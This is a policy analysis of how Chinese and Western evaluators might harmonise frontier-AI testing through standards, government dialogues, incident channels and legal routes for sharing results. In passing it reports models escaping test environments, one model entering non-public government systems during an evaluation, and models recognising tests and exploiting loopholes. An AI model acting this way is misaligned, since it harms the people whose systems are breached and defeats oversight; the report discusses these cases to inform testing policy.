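TC260, the cybersecurity committee, has the Chinese plans most relevant to frontier risks. In January 2025 it published a draft list of 24 current and future standards to implement its AI Safety Governance Framework. The list included standards on misuse for cyberattacks, some of them approved or in development, and plans for standards on loss of control, alignment, test benchmarks and agent safety. One entry was a guide to building guardrails against loss of control, but Concordia AI couldn't tell whether anyone was writing it (*AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). In March, a committee under the industry ministry published its own draft plan, which covered interpretability and risk classification and was due to be completed in two to three years.

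TC260 is planning standards on loss of control, but it isn't China's mirror committee for SC 42, so it doesn't represent China there. A TC260 test would need support from the mirror committee, or from another country, to get onto SC 42's agenda.

TC260's emergency guidelines of September 2025 sort AI incidents into harmful content, data security and attacks on AI systems. They grade each incident on four levels by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the social harm. Companies must report significant incidents to regulators. AI Safety in China noted that a model sharing hacking techniques counts as a harmful-content incident. A foreign reader looking for evidence of cyber capability would therefore have to search reports of harmful-content incidents.

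The mirror committee has moved faster on general evaluation. In December 2025 it published three national standards for large models, including one on test metrics and methods, which CESI calls China's first national evaluation framework for such models. Siemens was the only foreign company that helped write the first two parts. Western companies can therefore help draft Chinese tests, though few do.

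In July 2026, CESI and its partners released an international version of their QiuSuo benchmark suite, which covers computing power, language models, agents and robots. They want countries to recognize each other's evaluation results, according to SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* (2026). Mutual recognition is the most demanding degree of harmonization, and it would be easier to try with tests of general performance than with tests of weapons knowledge. European standards officials attended the launch, and CEN-CENELEC (2026) reported direct talks between the chair of its AI committee and the Chinese mirror committee.

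On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. For open-weight models, the most important part of the life cycle is the period before release. A standard requiring capability tests before release would do more for foreign users than rules for services already running.

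### Technical contribution or a bid for influence?

Much of the record looks like ordinary technical work. Standards on data quality and computing devices are useful and uncontroversial, and China has adopted some international standards word for word. In July 2025, the mirror committee prioritized adopting more of them and making domestic standards compatible with them, according to SESEC (2025).

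The same committee also wants to lead global standards, and a government plan set a target of helping to develop at least 20 international standards by 2026. At an April 2026 meeting in Beijing, Huawei reported on SC 42, CAICT on the ITU and Alibaba on internet standards. Participants concluded that standards had become critical for access to overseas markets. China also hosted a plenary of SC 42's parent committee in November 2025. SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* reported that China sent 29 experts and promoted a new group on neuromorphic computing.

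The evidence for influence is good but mostly points to commercial influence, which other countries also seek. CAISI's mandate includes securing American dominance of international standards, and the chair of the European committee also presents standards as a way to become more competitive. A company that wants to sell abroad has reason to accept foreign tests as well as promote its own.

The guidance on generative AI risks is a more serious warning sign for harmonization. Experts from Alibaba Cloud contribute to the international text and have also drafted a Chinese national standard on the same subject. They borrowed the international framework but expected to change its technical specifications so much that the national standard wouldn't count even as a modified adoption. Many of their Chinese colleagues wanted to publish the national version first to gain a first-mover advantage. So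 even when the same people write both documents, the two may share a framework but specify different tests.

### What to standardize when the tests keep changing

A test for dangerous capabilities can go out of date before a standards committee finishes voting on it. The enquiry vote alone takes 12 weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which was much better at hacking, less than 12 weeks after releasing GLM-5.2. The rules allow a project 36 months to reach the approval stage, and a full standard may get an extension of up to a year.

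Dozens of national bodies would have to read the test tasks, so faster voting wouldn't keep them private. Consensus is also a poor way to set thresholds, because so much money depends on them.

A reporting format would age much more slowly. It could require each result to state:

- the exact model version, and whether the tester used the weights or a company's service
- whether the test measured capability, propensity or safeguards
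- the tools, number of attempts and token limit
- the languages, and the grader's error rate in each
- which safeguards were on, and whether the tester tried to remove them
- the number of runs and the uncertainty of the score
- any signs that the model recognized the test or remembered the answers

With such a format, CAICT would have to report refusals separately from failed code, and CAISI would have to state how many American models it included in an average, but neither would have to publish its tasks.

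The rules allow for legal differences, as long as the options are few and clearly justified. A Chinese tester could report political content in a separate, optional field. The rules also let a committee pause its schedule while laboratories compare results, so a Chinese and a Western laboratory could try the format on the same open-weight model before the vote.

Most of the drafting could happen outside the committee. ANSI (2026) told Chinese readers in its newsletter that NIST, the US standards agency, is already testing "zero drafts", which collect comments before the formal process starts and are meant to shorten the time to consensus. If evaluators on both sides wrote and used a reporting format first, any participating country could then propose it for adoption, and voting would take 16 weeks. The laboratories would keep the tasks and replace them as models improve.

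## Putting model testing on the agenda of government talks

Evaluators can write a common reporting format themselves, but only governments can require a test before a model's release or authorize their own testers to share methods with a rival. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI risks several times since 2024. In November 2026 an American cabinet member said he expected the two sides to exchange testing methods, though neither side has publicly reported doing so.

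### Geneva, a two-year freeze and the Beijing summit

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risks in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The delegations included officials from the US Commerce Department, the Cyberspace Administration of China and China's industry ministry, which are involved in testing or regulation. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. Neither side announced joint work on testing.

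Later that year, the two countries agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* traces this agreement to the Geneva talks and reports that the two governments then did not formally discuss AI risks for two years.

The freeze ended when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and the two leaders agreed to establish an intergovernmental AI dialogue. China's announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. He thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks, but the governments didn't announce the dialogue's formal creation until September.

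Bessent's aim is awkward for China, because publishing a model's weights makes it available to every criminal with enough computing power. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, as summarized by AI Safety in China, warned against using security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models. Testing before release is a more promising subject for talks, since China could agree to it without giving up open weights. DeepSeek's new policy already makes open release depend on such tests.

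Chinese scholars had also asked for exchanges of this kind. Around the time of the summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation, talks on terminology, and joint exercises built around an imagined AI incident. Cai wanted the two countries to share evaluation and red-teaming methods. Their views aren't official policy, but they help shape the debate in China.

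The harder question is whose methods the two sides would use. In May, Bessent said he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead in AI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to start with "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world". Cai wrote that China wouldn't accept a passive place in assessment frameworks that the US had defined alone. An exchange could avoid this dispute if each side only explained its own practice. For example, CAISI could describe how it limits a model's attempts, and Shanghai AI Laboratory could describe how it decides that a model belongs in the yellow zone.

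### What the Washington summit set up

In September 2026, American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, where he and Trump agreed on a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents.

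ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments. Both describe an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", and neither quoted passage mentions testing. The White House called the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

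The difference in names is probably harmless, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. But researchers usually reserve the term for AI far beyond human ability, so the first meeting should confirm that the dialogue covers the models people use today, which are the ones CAISI and CAICT test.

The leaders also disagreed about how much to do. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Trump resisted new curbs, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026).

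China scheduled the next round for November. On October 8, a reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The foreign ministry referred the reporter to the "competent department" without naming it.

### Bessent's statement and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent went further than either September announcement. He said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would cover methods rather than results, so it could make the two sides' tests more comparable without either side revealing what a particular model can do.

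China had made no matching promise. Its public summary of the dialogue didn't include testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of November 17, the governments hadn't announced a date for the exchange.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's "safety risks" and for keeping AI under human control. It doesn't mention testing, the dialogue or the incident channel. A longer Xinhua version has "security risks" instead, presumably another translation of *anquan*.

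Bessent gave an American account in a television interview the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The article includes nothing about a testing exchange. A model test couldn't check the military agreement or the proposed red line on nuclear launches. Bessent also described American technological leadership as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

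BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement. But BigGo is a news aggregator, and neither Xinhua nor Bessent described any guardrail beyond the military one.

The testing exchange therefore remains a plan. Officials may have met quietly, since accounts of leaders' meetings often leave out technical talks, but evaluators can't use the outcome until one side publishes an agenda or agreed methods. In Shenzhen, the two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. That plan would be a natural place for a commitment on testing, because the Chinese foreign ministry presented AI talks in September as part of building the relationship. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

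Trump's position in Shenzhen limits what such a commitment could contain. He opposed global regulation that might control or stifle AI but said AI's harmful elements needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Two teams can compare how they run a hacking test without accepting any global rule, but Trump would probably reject a shared threshold that delays a model's release. Xi has asked for more, including shared governance rules and technical standards. For now, a voluntary exchange of methods is about the most that both leaders' positions allow.

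### What the incident channel leaves undefined

The incident channel is meant to let either government quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. But according to EconoTimes, public documents don't state who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert.

Who staffs the channel affects what each side can learn. A duty officer can pass on a warning at night but probably can't say which version of the model is involved, what systems it can reach or whether it is still running. Evaluators could answer those questions but would need permission to share the information. The channel probably needs a desk that is always staffed and specialists on call.

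Deciding what triggers an alert is harder. Three cases show the range:

- A criminal in a third country attacks an American hospital with a Chinese open-weight model. The Chinese government may know nothing about it until Washington calls.
- A model escapes from its test environment and attacks the developer's own systems, as MiniMax reported of M4. Nobody outside the company suffers any damage.
- A laboratory finds, before release, that its model can break into a company network by itself. Nothing has gone wrong yet.

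Most people would call the first case an incident. The third is the most useful to hear about, because the developer can still hold back the weights. TC260's guidelines grade incidents by what they affect and how much harm they do, so a channel based on those guidelines could miss the third case. Choosing a trigger for that case means agreeing on a test and a threshold, which red lines also require.

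Tests can also cause incidents. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. If a model did this to a Chinese government system, Beijing might take it for an American attack. Christopher LaRoche warned of such misreadings in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes. He argued that the United States and China have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond.

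An alert about an open-weight model would have to describe how the attack works and how to defend against it. The government sending it might hesitate, because the other government could use the same information to carry out its own attack.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but didn't agree until 1971 on which nuclear accidents they had to report to each other. AI evaluators can't wait eight years to define which incidents to report. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. A practice alert about an invented incident would be an easy way to start, and it would quickly show whether the two sides agree on what counts as a serious incident.

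### Which agencies would have to attend

The Treasury has been the most visible American agency in these talks. It has a practical interest in cyber tests because it has been working with the 11 largest US banks to repair software flaws that new AI models could exploit. But it doesn't test frontier models, and trade negotiators can't settle technical questions such as how many attempts a model should get at a hacking task.

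The table is based on what each body does, since the governments' announcements didn't name the participants.

| Subject | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for cyber tests | CAISI, NSA | CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Methods for biology and chemistry tests | CAISI | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Rules for testing before release | White House, Commerce Department | Cyberspace Administration, industry ministry, TC260 |
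| Incident alerts | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, State Department | National computer emergency response center, foreign ministry |

The NSA is a difficult participant because its cyber benchmark is classified. CAISI has published much of its method for testing Chinese models, so it could explain that method without revealing anything new. But CAISI has no permanent director, so it may struggle to get permission.

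A Chinese delegation made up only of regulators would know the content rules but might not be able to explain a biology test. CnAISDA could help by bringing evaluators from CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory into the same delegation as the officials who set China's requirements.

Geneva showed that attendance alone wouldn't be enough. A small working group could meet between summits, try one testing method on a published model, and report back. The September agreements give some reason for hope. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw them as an effort to make stability more durable through working-level contacts, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

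The political case for sending experts also has some support in Washington. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials said talks would give the United States insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Knowing this could make Chinese evaluators more guarded, so the working group would do better to start with methods both sides have already published.

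### China at the AI summits

China has taken part in the international AI summits since the first one, but most of the testing commitments have come from groups that didn't include China.

| Summit | Main declaration | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Shared concern about catastrophic risk | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' plan to work on shared risk thresholds | Did not sign | Signed |
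| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation on secure and trustworthy AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |

Both countries accepted the general texts from Bletchley and New Delhi. China did not join the Seoul statement, which would have been the most useful to evaluators because it concerned the level of risk at which developers or governments should act.

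Bletchley had a similar split. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and AI companies that didn't include China backed government testing of new models before release. Britain had invited China despite objections from some British politicians, because it thought a summit on frontier risks needed the other leading AI power. Britain could therefore act as a go-between on testing methods. Its institute has tested several Chinese models, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has used the institute's Inspect software. British and Chinese evaluators could compare their settings for one public benchmark without waiting for the US government.

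### Outside the institutes' network

China also isn't a member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes. This is partly due to timing. The network grew out of a statement on safety science at the Seoul summit that China hadn't joined. When its members first met in November 2024, three months before CnAISDA launched, China had no single institute to send.

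Distrust is probably a larger obstacle now. The network's members share test methods, and some of them assess Chinese models as possible security threats.

China's absence from the network hurts both sides. The network has tested models in Mandarin without an institute from mainland China, although disagreements over Mandarin answers were among its main problems. Chinese evaluators had no say in the network's guide to automated testing. Full membership may not be feasible, but the network could invite CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory to translate and grade one set of harmless prompts. Neither side would have to share secrets, and the results would show how often their graders disagree.

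### The World AI Cooperation Organization

At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in the city. Beijing presents it mainly as a way to give developing countries access to AI and a say in how it is governed. An action plan China published at the conference also called for a system of risk testing and evaluation, but included no tests or thresholds.

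The organization could help countries that use Chinese open-weight models but have no testing institute. The institutes' network includes few of them, and Kenya is its only African member. A joint laboratory could test a model in local languages and warn several governments at once.

It could also deepen the division. If the organization taught its members to use China's content test while the network promoted its own methods, a third country could receive two safety scores for the same model and be unable to reconcile them. Because Trump opposes global regulation, the United States is unlikely to join and argue for common methods from inside.

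China says it opposes such divisions. On November 16, after the United States signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine countries, the Chinese foreign ministry objected to "closed, exclusive" circles in AI. Beijing could apply the same principle to its own organization by having it use Inspect and the network's published guide and by inviting Western evaluators to check the results.

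## Working through organizations that connect Chinese and Western evaluators

The American and Chinese governments have not publicly begun to exchange testing methods, but a few organizations already bring evaluators from the two sides together. These organizations have made the most progress on a shared vocabulary. They have also produced some shared methods and some access to officials, but it is unclear whether they have led to a joint test of a dangerous capability.

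### Concordia AI

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that runs the risk monitor and assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, also advises on AI policy in China and trains Chinese safety researchers.

Much of Concordia AI's work helps foreigners understand Chinese terms and debates. It translates articles by Chinese experts, publishes the English newsletter AI Safety in China and reports each year on the state of the field. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) uses "safety/security" wherever a Chinese text leaves the meaning of *anquan* open. A reader who sees only "safety" could mistake a standard on protecting training data for one on dangerous capabilities. Concordia AI also briefs Western developers in person. In October 2026 its staff briefed technical employees at OpenAI's headquarters, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026).

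Its main contribution to shared methods is the risk management framework it wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework shows that Chinese evaluators can work in a familiar format, and Western developers can compare it with their own. But both authors are Chinese organizations, so no Western evaluator has to accept its thresholds.

Concordia AI also has some access to officials. By 2024 it was deputy chief expert of the safety committee in an industry alliance that four central government departments oversee. The alliance later released China's AI Safety Commitments. Safety testing was one of the four topics at Concordia AI's annual forum at the World AI Conference in 2024, and the 2026 speakers included Yoshua Bengio, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. CAICT had other reasons to add deception and loss of control to its benchmark, including the models' own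 behavior, so the addition is not clear evidence of Concordia AI's influence.

Zhou, Ng and Tse state that no government or political group funds Concordia AI. They disclose consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, which they say were for work unrelated to their report, but they don't name the companies or the amounts. DeepSeek's commission in 2026 created a more direct conflict of interest. A yearly list of clients and fees would let readers judge such conflicts.

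### Unofficial dialogues and university centers

In a Track 2 dialogue, people outside government discuss problems that their governments find hard to discuss. A Track 1.5 dialogue also includes officials. In May 2024, Concordia AI counted at least 40 such dialogues between China and the United States alone. But only eight dialogues between China and Western countries had focused on AI since 2022, and only two of those on frontier safety. Most participants were foreign policy and military experts. They can agree that a model must not help anyone make a pathogen, but they need biologists and evaluators to decide how to test whether it could.

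The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have a better mix of people for this purpose because computer scientists lead them. The Safe AI Forum organizes the series, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, and finds local partners for the meetings. Its partner in Shanghai in 2025 was the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Andrew Yao works. The participants speak only for themselves, which probably makes it easier for them to sign red lines that their governments would not, but also means that nobody is responsible for turning the red lines into tests.

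The scientists' visits can give them access to senior officials. Around the time of the Shanghai dialogue, Geoffrey Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI noted that the official accounts don't reveal which AI risks they discussed, so outsiders can't tell whether testing came up.

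The dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has run since 2019. It deals mainly with national security and military AI, so it is better suited to discussing incident alerts and human control of weapons than benchmarks. After years of meetings, its participants know each other and can keep talking when their governments stop, as the two governments did after the Geneva talks.

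The same Tsinghua center co-hosted a 2025 workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with a second Tsinghua institute, two Oxford University centers, the Carnegie Endowment and Concordia AI. Under the workshop's Chatham House rules, participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. These rules encourage frankness, but an evaluator who wasn't there can't cite a Chinese laboratory's position. In July 2026, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance held a public forum for more than 300 people, described in its *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). A forum of that size helps people meet, but a dozen evaluators would make more progress on a test protocol.

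### Two shared scientific reports

The International AI Safety Report gives governments a review of the evidence on AI risks. The countries at the Bletchley summit asked for it, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition. The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities from two meetings that Singapore hosted, in April 2025 and May 2026. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of the current version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI.

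Chinese evaluators had a much larger part in the Singapore Consensus:

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | Singapore Consensus 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Chinese roles | Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, senior advisers | Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen and Brian Tse, 5 of 14 on the steering committee |
| Chinese writers | Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI | Galeev and Ng |
| Chinese government's role | Nominated a member of the advisory panel | None; all contributors took part as individuals |
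| Chinese test bodies | None listed | Staff of CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Chinese companies | None among the industry reviewers | Staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei |
| Western government testers | UK AISI, in the secretariat | Staff of UK AISI and the EU AI Office |

China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the panel for the *International AI Safety Report*, according to the British government's July 2025 membership list. The panel gave only technical feedback and the independent writers had the final say, so Zeng's membership doesn't mean that Beijing approved the findings.

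The same list included a lawyer from the US Commerce Department, but the United States is not among the countries named in the published report. *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that the US commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. Bengio called the decision "largely symbolic" because the report doesn't depend on American support. CAISI's staff can still use the report's evidence, but they can't tell a Chinese counterpart that both governments have endorsed it.

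The lack of Chinese companies among the reviewers is a more practical problem. According to the report, China produced 24.2% of the notable models of 2024, a figure Xu (2026) repeats in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*. The developers of those models could have corrected mistakes about their tests or supplied missing results.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit its loopholes, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. This gives Chinese and Western evaluators a common account of the problem, but Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations.

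Casper and Mindermann go further into method. They want each evaluation report to state the version of the system, its environment, the task, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, what counted as success and why the result says anything about a real risk. CAICT and CAISI could both adopt this list without changing a single test. Other recommendations would change the tests themselves:

- Testers should assume that they have seen less than the worst a model can do. They can get closer to the worst case by testing versions without refusals or with slightly altered weights.
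- Developers of open-weight models should find out before release what the model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it for harm. DeepSeek's policy requires a test without guardrails, which is a weaker check.
- Researchers should build safety benchmarks that work in many languages.

The Singapore text also takes a useful position on self-replication, on which Fudan University and UK AISI had reached opposite conclusions. It fits both groups' results into one account, citing their studies as early evidence about particular abilities while cautioning that such results don't show that current systems could cause a full loss of control. It lists Pan Xudong of Fudan and a UK AISI staff member as contributors, though that doesn't mean Pan has withdrawn the claim that models crossed a red line.

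The Singapore priorities are not binding. Their best chance of influencing Chinese practice is probably through Zhou Bowen, who also chairs TC260's AI safety working group. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for exploring ways for countries to recognize each other's evaluation results, AI Safety in China reported.

### How close have the two sides come to a joint test?

In a joint test, Chinese and Western teams would choose the tasks together, run them on the same model and share responsibility for one set of results. The closest examples each lack part of this. Shanghai AI Laboratory used British software but chose its own tasks. Concordia AI compared an OpenAI model with DeepSeek's but designed the comparison itself.

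Chinese and American companies have worked on the same testing standards. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a nongovernmental organization set up under a UN framework, released two standards for testing the security of generative AI, according to Zhou, Ng and Tse. Ant Group employees wrote most of the one on language models. Other writers and reviewers of the two standards came from Baidu, Tencent, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the US standards agency NIST. One standard has five tests for "excessive agency", meant to prevent unintended consequences when an application acts. A Chinese and an American laboratory could run those tests on the same open-weight model and compare the results.

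Closed models are harder to evaluate because the developer wants to protect the weights and the evaluator wants to protect the tasks. Casper and Mindermann describe a double-blind arrangement in which the evaluator can't access the model's parameters and the developer can't find out which tests the evaluator runs. For example, a host in Singapore could load an American model and a set of Chinese tasks into a sealed computing environment, run the test and release only the scores. Casper and Mindermann consider such systems possible, but engineers still have to build them, and the parties have to agree how much access each test needs. Both sides would also have to trust the host. An open-weight model would be an easier first trial, since only the tasks would need protection.

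### Official limits in China and suspicion in Washington

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but warns that the search for common ground can hide how the Party's plans for AI as a source of national strength constrain Chinese companies and scientists. It also warns that this search can hide the fact that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. An organization in Beijing can't ignore the Party's constraints even if it takes no government money. Concordia AI has published results that are favorable to American models and show weak safeguards in DeepSeek's, so the authorities tolerate at least that much. Foreign readers should be more careful about subjects on which Concordia AI has published nothing, because they can't tell whether it found nothing or chose not to publish.

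International contacts have also influenced policy debate in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that leading Chinese figures helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject there by attending Bletchley and supporting a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, although economic growth still came first. This is the best evidence that unofficial contacts can change what the authorities are willing to consider.

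In Washington, the same contacts can look like foreign interference. Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, spoke at an event in the US Senate a month after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a moratorium on new data centers. Xue called the AI race "an inaccurate narrative" and argued for "safe zones" of cooperation on safety. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, described the event as the culmination of a foreign influence campaign. Audiences should know about Xue's government role, but it doesn't affect whether a shared hacking test would work. Accusations like this could still make American evaluators reluctant to attend the next meeting.

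Tse answers such suspicion in a Time article, arguing that China does take the risks seriously. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Tse also discussed shared red lines, common risk frameworks and emergency plans, with Singapore as a bridge. Casper and Mindermann appeal to self-interest, pointing out that Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but work together on safety information because an accident hurts both. The comparison works well for testing methods but is weaker for detailed results, because a report on a successful hack might help an attacker in a way that a report on a cracked wing doesn't.

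### A small circle of people

The work depends on very few people. Ng has written for both scientific reports, manages Concordia AI's part in UN talks and Track 2 dialogues, and is an Oxford affiliate, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. Gabriel Wagner wrote every signed post in Concordia AI's newsletter from May to October 2026, alone or with Erik Lindblad. If two or three such people changed jobs, foreign evaluators would lose much of their regular information about Chinese testing.

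The Western participants also overlap. Stephen Casper worked on both reports, and Scott Singer of Carnegie wrote for the International AI Safety Report and convenes Track 2 dialogues, according to Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang have leading roles in both reports and in IDAIS. When the two reports and IDAIS agree, the agreement comes partly from the same people, so it is weaker evidence of a consensus than it seems.

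Foreign readers can also mistake Concordia AI's view for China's. The organization's staff choose which articles to translate, and journalists ask Tse what Chinese experts think. In July 2026, Tse told Sixth Tone that Chinese discussion of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure had increased. That is probably right, but people who attend AI safety forums worry about these risks more than most officials do.

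Concordia AI partly guards against this by publishing the databases behind its counts of papers and policies, and by acknowledging in its 2024 report that China's industry associations were working mainly on content and data security rather than frontier risks. A foreign evaluator can use its summaries to find the relevant Chinese documents, then check the TC260 or CAICT text before describing a position as China's.

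## Exchanging test results across the legal and political barriers

Concordia AI and the scientists' dialogues can introduce evaluators to each other, but someone still has to transfer the test materials. Suppose an American evaluator has tested a Chinese model and wants to send a colleague in Beijing the scores, the tasks and the logs of what the model did. The main laws that apply cover weapons technology, trade secrets and espionage rather than AI tests, and they can treat a score very differently from the log behind it.

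### Sending results out of the United States

The sender should first check whether the material is public. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) don't cover information that anyone can obtain without restrictions. Section 734.7 treats a draft as published if the author sends it to a foreign co-author and intends to publish it. Section 734.8 exempts research that the researchers intend and are free to publish. A developer may check a draft for its own trade secrets, but an evaluator who gives the developer a veto over publication loses this exemption.

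The EAR can control unpublished material if it is "technology", which section 772.1 defines roughly as information needed to develop, produce or use something. A report that a model solved 14 of 40 hacking challenges doesn't teach anyone to build anything, but a log in which the model works out how to break into a browser might. Control entry 4E001 covers technology for developing intrusion software, and 1E001 covers technology for producing listed pathogens and toxins. Sending either kind to China normally requires a license. Under section 734.13, explaining it to a Chinese citizen at a workshop in California also counts as an export, unless that person is a permanent US resident.

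Most other unpublished test material falls into a catch-all class called EAR99, which can usually go to China without a license. The main exception here is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive anything covered by the EAR.

The US Commerce Department added Zhipu, now Z.ai, to its Entity List in January 2025, alleging that the company's AI research helped modernize China's military. The listing requires a license even for EAR99 material, and the department presumes that it will refuse one. An American tester could therefore send unpublished advice on fixing a weak safeguard to an unlisted Chinese company but not to Z.ai. Sending the advice through Concordia AI wouldn't avoid the restriction. Z.ai can still read CAISI's published assessment of GLM-5.2, and Americans can still receive Z.ai's results under the listing.

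The list also includes an evaluator, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the department added in March 2025. The academy is a member of CnAISDA, so an American who sends unpublished methods to the whole network would be sending them to a listed body. In September 2025 the department extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but in November it suspended that change for a year. A sender now has to check who owns the recipient and whether the suspension still applies.

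Section 744.11 has an exception that lets people share less sensitive technology with listed organizations while developing a standard. Z.ai could probably help draft a common reporting format under this exception.

Classification also limits which results can be shared. Executive Order 13526 lets the US government classify information it owns, produces or controls, including information about weapons of mass destruction and weaknesses in infrastructure. CAISI's evaluations are unclassified, but the NSA's cyber benchmark is classified. A private laboratory's own findings on biology or hacking usually fall outside the classification system, but the Atomic Energy Act restricts data on nuclear weapon design no matter who produced it. A private tester that gets a model to explain a nuclear weapon design might not be able to lawfully send the answer to anyone abroad.

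The last check is the contract, because developers that give testers early access usually ask for confidentiality. Federal employees also risk prosecution and dismissal under the Trade Secrets Act if they disclose a company's confidential information without authorization. So even when export rules allow CAISI to share a result, it may still need the developer's consent.

British testers are subject to UK export laws, and the EAR still apply to American technology once it is abroad. If CAISI gives UK AISI an unpublished exploit method, UK AISI can't simply pass it on to Shanghai.

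### Sending results out of China

A Chinese evaluator first has to consider the Data Security Law of 2021. Article 21 defines two protected classes, "important" data and the more sensitive "core" data. The Cyberspace Administration eased the requirements in March 2024 with Articles 2 and 3 of its provisions on cross-border data. An organization now doesn't have to submit data for export review as important data unless the authorities have identified them as important. Data from academic cooperation can also leave without a review if they contain no personal information or important data. Ordinary tables of scores should therefore be exportable without a review.

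Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. CAISI isn't a law enforcement body, but it belongs to the department that enforces the Entity List, so a cautious lawyer at CAICT might still want approval before sending it test results.

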